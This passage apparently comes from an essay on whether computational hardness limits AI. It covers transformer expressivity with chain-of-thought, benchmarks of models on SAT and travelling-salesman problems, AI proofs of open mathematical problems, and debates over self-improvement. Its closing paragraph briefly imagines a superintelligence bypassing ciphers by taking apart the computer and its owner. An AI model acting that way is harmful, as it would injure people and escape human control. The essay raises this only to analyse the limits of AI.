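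The timing of human evolution is a problem for this view. Humans evolved from an ape-like ancestor within several million years, while Earth may keep its oceans for another billion years. If the last step was nearly impossible, it would probably have taken much longer after the earlier steps were complete. The essay addresses this by dividing intelligence into a hard part and an easy part. It proposes that the hard part appeared by chance, which could have happened in any suitable animal over a very long period, and that ordinary selection then quickly improved the easy part. Its author later called this treatment of the selection effect oversimplified.

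Our existence tells us little about how likely evolution was to produce human-level minds, because we would find ourselves on a planet where it had done so whether that was common or extremely rare. But this selection effect applies only to what was needed to produce observers. Octopuses, crows and dolphins also solve unfamiliar problems, and our existence does not depend on their intelligence. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom used this kind of evidence in 2012 to argue that much of the evolution of intelligence cannot have required extraordinary luck.

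The remaining step is from clever animals to people. Fossil skulls show that brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, through many intermediate sizes. This looks more like selection improving something that already worked than a single lucky change, although skulls cannot show how the brains were organised.

Machine learning provides a more direct test. According to the essay, the hard step lay somewhere beyond the software of its time, and its author named proving mathematical theorems as creative work that narrow AI could not do. Trained models have since proved VP ≠ VNP. Either proving such theorems does not require the lucky ingredient, or training can find it.

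## Does computational hardness limit what AI systems can do?

The amount of computation needed to run a trained language model is easy to calculate. The model generates text one token at a time, and applying its weights takes the same number of operations for each token, whether the token is easy or hard to predict. The model also compares each new token with all the earlier ones, a process called attention, which takes more operations as the text grows. A text of T tokens contains about T²/2 pairs of tokens, so the total number of operations grows at most in proportion to T².

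The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, and it can handle a million tokens at once, according to *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026). With one multiplication and one addition per weight, that is about 10¹¹ operations per token. Suppose that comparing one pair of tokens takes another million operations. The total is then

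10¹¹ × T + 10⁶ × T²/2

For 10,000 tokens this comes to about 10¹⁵ operations, nearly all of them from the weights. For a million tokens it comes to 6 × 10¹⁷, mostly from attention. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about a second for the short text and ten minutes for the long one. Many models use forms of attention that need less computation, so their operation counts grow more slowly as the text gets longer.

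The amount of computation stays manageable only if the number of tokens does. A model that checked a truth table by writing one token per row would need about a million tokens for a formula with 20 variables and about 10¹⁸ for one with 60.

### What reasoning steps add

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much these steps extend the range of problems a transformer can solve.

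Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a text lists a long series of swaps between cups. A transformer that must name the final cup without writing intermediate steps can use only a fixed number of layers. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no such transformer can answer correctly for lists of every length. But if a transformer writes down the ball's position after each swap, it can compute each new position from only the previous position and the next swap.

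| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a small part of P that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve |
| About log n | At most, problems that need only about log n memory |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed list of states can compute, such as the ball's position |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

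Merrill and Sabharwal proved that polynomially many tokens are enough to solve every problem in P by having a transformer simulate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps, recording the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol the machine reads next, the transformer adds up the moves to get the machine's current position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and looks up the symbol it wrote there.

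An ordinary computer can reproduce t tokens of a transformer's output on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² steps. So if P ≠ NP, no transformer that writes polynomially many tokens can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem.

The Turing machine proof uses an idealised form of attention and slightly modified layers. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) say that relating such theorems to the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge.

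*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on simple problems, such as deciding which of two symbols is more common in a list. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing as the lists grew, although a transformer with the right weights can find a majority without any reasoning steps. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was almost always right, and the number of tokens it used grew in proportion to the length of the list.

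### What human-level output shows

If a model does a task as well as a person, and the number of tokens it needs grows polynomially with the size of the problem, then it does the task in polynomial time, given its weights. Everyday conversation is already such a task. A model's performance is more direct evidence that a task can be computed efficiently than human performance is, because nobody can count the operations in a brain.

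The qualification "given its weights" excludes the computation used in training, just as P/poly excludes the computation needed to find the advice. If larger problems needed ever larger models, the computation per token would grow too. The conclusion also fails if the number of tokens grows exponentially with problem size, and only tests on problems of increasing size can detect that growth.

Success on ordinary cases does not show that the general problem is in P. A model that plans good holidays may fail on an itinerary problem contrived to encode a SAT formula.

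### Tests on problems of growing size

In *OPT-Engine*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 travelling salesman problems with increasing numbers of cities. On small problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 listed the possible tours one by one, and its token use rose with the number of cities. Beyond a certain size, it switched to quick rules, such as going to the nearest unvisited city. Its token use then levelled off and its tours got worse.

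*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had found a similar pattern in older models on puzzles. The models used more tokens as the puzzles got harder, then fewer as their accuracy collapsed. At least on maps, the pattern seems to arise because the model switches from exhaustive search to a heuristic that takes less computation, much as people settle for good tours instead of the shortest ones.

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested models on pairs of 3-SAT formulas that differed by one small edit. Exactly one formula in each pair had a solution, and a model scored only if it classified both correctly. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right with 25 variables. With 50 variables its score fell to 35%, and about four in five runs timed out. Random guessing would score 25%, and an ordinary SAT solver settles formulas of this size almost instantly. GPT-5 remained accurate at 50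 variables on 2-SAT, which has a polynomial-time algorithm.

Models struggle even with formulas that are easy for a SAT solver, so NP-hardness may not explain their failures. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) found little relation between the number of tokens models used and the number of conflicts a solver encountered. Among formulas without a solution, random ones were the easiest for the solver. Nemotron 3 Ultra answered 28 of these, reached its limit of 16,384 tokens every time, and got one right.

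Accuracy can also fall sharply on problems that have fast algorithms. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, on a set of such tasks, the number of correct answers fell exponentially with problem size, although the length of the correct answers grew only polynomially. Accumulating small errors would produce this pattern. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, a chain of 1,000 steps is entirely right 37% of the time, and a chain of 5,000 steps only 0.7%. A falling success rate on larger problems is therefore weak evidence that computational hardness is the cause.

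### Letting models write code

Models do much better when a separate program carries out the steps. Chen and colleagues compared how DeepSeek-V3.2 did when it reasoned only in text, used Python without an optimisation solver, or wrote the problem out for a solver. They counted an answer as correct if its value was within 0.1% of the optimum.

| Problem and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
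| Travelling salesman, text only | 58% | 10% | 2% |
| Travelling salesman, Python | 85% | 70% | 44% |
| Travelling salesman, solver | 92% | 86% | 80% |
| Knapsack, text only | 89% | 78% | 46% |
| Knapsack, solver | 92% | 92% | 96% |
| Network flow, text only | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Network flow, solver | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Network flow is the problem of sending goods through a network at the lowest cost. Its standard form has polynomial-time algorithms, yet the model did worse on it when working in text than on the NP-hard knapsack problem. When the model used a solver, the main remaining source of error was describing the problem incorrectly. Adding one or two simple conditions, such as forbidding a particular road, noticeably lowered accuracy even though it hardly changed the mathematics.

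The programs that models write also change with problem size. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) studied tasks such as matching people to partners they prefer. For groups of 10, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote programs that tried a textbook algorithm, checked the result, and searched every possibility if it failed. For groups of 30 or more, their programs replaced the full search with heuristics, which became less reliable as the groups grew.

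*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi et al., 2026), the most recent of these tests, paired 12 NP-complete problems with closely related problems in P, such as colouring a graph with three colours and colouring it with two. Twelve models each wrote one Python program per problem statement, and a program passed only if it got every test case right. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, passing 68.4% of the NP-complete statements and 94.4% of those in P. The averages for all 12 models were 35.4% and 63.8%.

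These scores partly measure reading comprehension, because Sayeedi and colleagues had a model repeatedly reword the problem statements to make other models fail. Between the original and final wording, average accuracy fell from 61% to 42% on the NP-complete problems and from 86% to 56% on the problems in P.

Raising the time limit from one second to ten increased average accuracy on the NP-complete problems from 28.5% to only 31.9%. Sayeedi and colleagues infer that most failures were not due to slow programs. The small gain alone can't establish this, because a 2ⁿ algorithm can handle only about three more items in ten times as long. But on these problems, 44% of failures were crashes, 33% were wrong answers and only 23% were timeouts, which supports their inference. Hardness may still have caused some of the wrong answers, since some programs used a quick heuristic where the problem required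 an exact method.

### Open problems in mathematics

AI systems have solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), a blog post of 25 November, lists several from that month alone. They include the Riemann hypothesis, VP ≠ VNP, and a proof that the new n^2.25 exponent for multiplying matrices is the best possible. Another result shows that a Fourier transform of N numbers, a basic tool of signal processing, takes about N × √(log N) operations of a certain kind, compared with about N × log N for the standard method since the 1960s. Aaronson feels "for the first time ever" that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off.

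AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet GPT-5 could not reliably classify formulas with 50 variables. This is partly because the mathematical results come from newer models, but differences between the tasks matter more for complexity theory.

Because a program such as Lean can check a formal proof, a system can make many attempts and throw away the failures. If each independent attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, 5,000 attempts will produce at least one correct proof 99.3% of the time. By contrast, in the SAT tests, a model had to give one answer within a limited time, and a claim that a formula has no solution came with no proof to check.

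A model can also use earlier work connected to a mathematical problem, while a random formula gives it little information besides the clauses. OpenAI's system solved only some of the thousands of open problems it tried, but a general method for an NP-hard problem would have to work on every instance.

AI systems have found proofs that had eluded the best human mathematicians. This doesn't suggest that AI can solve NP-hard problems efficiently in general, but it does show that AI can find such proofs without that ability.

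### The argument from diminishing returns

Some writers accept that machines can match people but argue that computational hardness will keep machines from getting much further. The futurist Ramez Naam made this case in two blog posts, which the writer Gwern quotes and criticises in *Complexity no bar to AI*. Naam argued that the difficulty of designing a mind probably grows faster than linearly with its intelligence. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

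The 70% figure doesn't follow from the example. Under this rule, doubling the designer's ability multiplies the intelligence of what it builds by √2, or about 1.41. The team built an AI twice as intelligent as itself, so that AI should build a successor about 2.83 times as intelligent as the team. The successor would be 41% more intelligent than the AI, not 30% less.

Naam's second post has a better version, in which the gains shrink with each generation. Suppose a team at level 1 can design a mind at level 2, each mind designs the next, and a mind at level N does N times as much design work as the team on the same hardware. The table shows the result after ten generations.

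| Work needed to design a mind at level N | Level reached with fixed hardware | Level reached if hardware doubles each generation |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to N | 1,024 | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Proportional to N² | 4 | 1,024 |
| Proportional to 2ᴺ | 4 | 15 |

Naam is right that progress levels off in the last two rows if hardware is fixed. Gwern objects that an AI could obtain more hardware or spend more time. That removes the limit if difficulty grows quadratically, but it is a weaker answer if difficulty grows exponentially, because hardware would then have to keep doubling to produce roughly steady gains.

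Complexity theory doesn't determine which row is correct. The rows depend on a numerical scale of intelligence on which difficulty grows at a known rate, and nobody has established such a scale. NP-hardness describes how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its input, and "level of intelligence" is not an input size.

### Gwern's replies

Gwern thinks every step of the broader argument that computational hardness limits AI is doubtful or false. The steps are that most tasks that matter are NP-hard, that even the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals, that solving larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards, and that these rewards have only small long-term effects.

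Many tasks don't require an exact answer in the worst case, although some problems are NP-hard even to approximate. Engineers can also often change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow lines painted on the floor, and a self-driving car can use laser sensors that would distract a human driver.

Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, so two agents may face the same growth rate but work at very different speeds. Gwern suggests that better code and more hardware could make the largest solvable problems several times larger. That is plausible for an n² algorithm, which needs only four times the computation to handle twice the input, but a 2ⁿ algorithm needs about a trillion times the computation to go from 40 items to 80.

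Better heuristics can achieve more than faster hardware. *Transferable knowledge graphs with executable learned operators for algorithm design* (2026) used language models to build heuristics for the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. On the same map of 1,002 cities, one method's tours were about 55% longer than the shortest possible tour when it used the small model GPT-4o mini, and about 9% longer when it used GPT-5.2.

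Small advantages can also have large effects, especially in competition. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. People have about 113 times as many neurons as cats. Although each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, people, unlike cats, have transformed the planet.

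Gwern points out that AI systems need not be better than people at any single task to have a large effect. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a trained program, while each human expert takes decades to train.

### Which limits complexity theory supports

Critics of this position accept that complexity theory does not rule out superhuman AI, but argue that computational hardness still limits how far AI can surpass people and how fast it can improve. In the comments on *10 quick takes about AGI*, one reader suggests that intelligence will eventually reduce to searching for the best answer by trial and error, so the rapidly growing number of possibilities sets a "soft limit". The post's author replies that people design engines and computer chips without trying every possible design, whereas evolution could not produce them in billions of years.

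If P ≠ NP, there is a limit to how well any AI on ordinary hardware can solve NP-hard problems, but nothing in the theory puts that limit close to the human level. Computers already far outperform people on two of these problems without having reached the limit. In the knapsack problem, people usually miss the best selection from a dozen items, while computers can check every combination in a fraction of a second. In the traveling salesman problem, computers have found provably shortest tours of more than 100,000 stars.

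Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft whom Gwern also quotes, makes the same mistake. He wrote that because some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, people who work at the frontier of such problems need not fear running out of work, at least for now. But those problems are hard for people too. Gwern gave chess and Go as counterexamples, and the 2026 proofs are more direct ones.

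The claim about speed is harder to assess. AI research may include problems on which each improvement takes much more computation and experimentation than the last, which would slow progress. But a hardness proof for some general version of these problems would not show how quickly the required effort grows on the instances researchers face. Estimating that requires data on how much effort each past improvement took.

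A hard limit may not protect what people expect it to. *10 quick takes about AGI* predicts that some ciphers will resist even a superintelligence, but that this probably wouldn't matter much to an AI powerful enough to take apart both the computer and its owner. Attackers already get around strong ciphers by stealing keys or exploiting faulty software.
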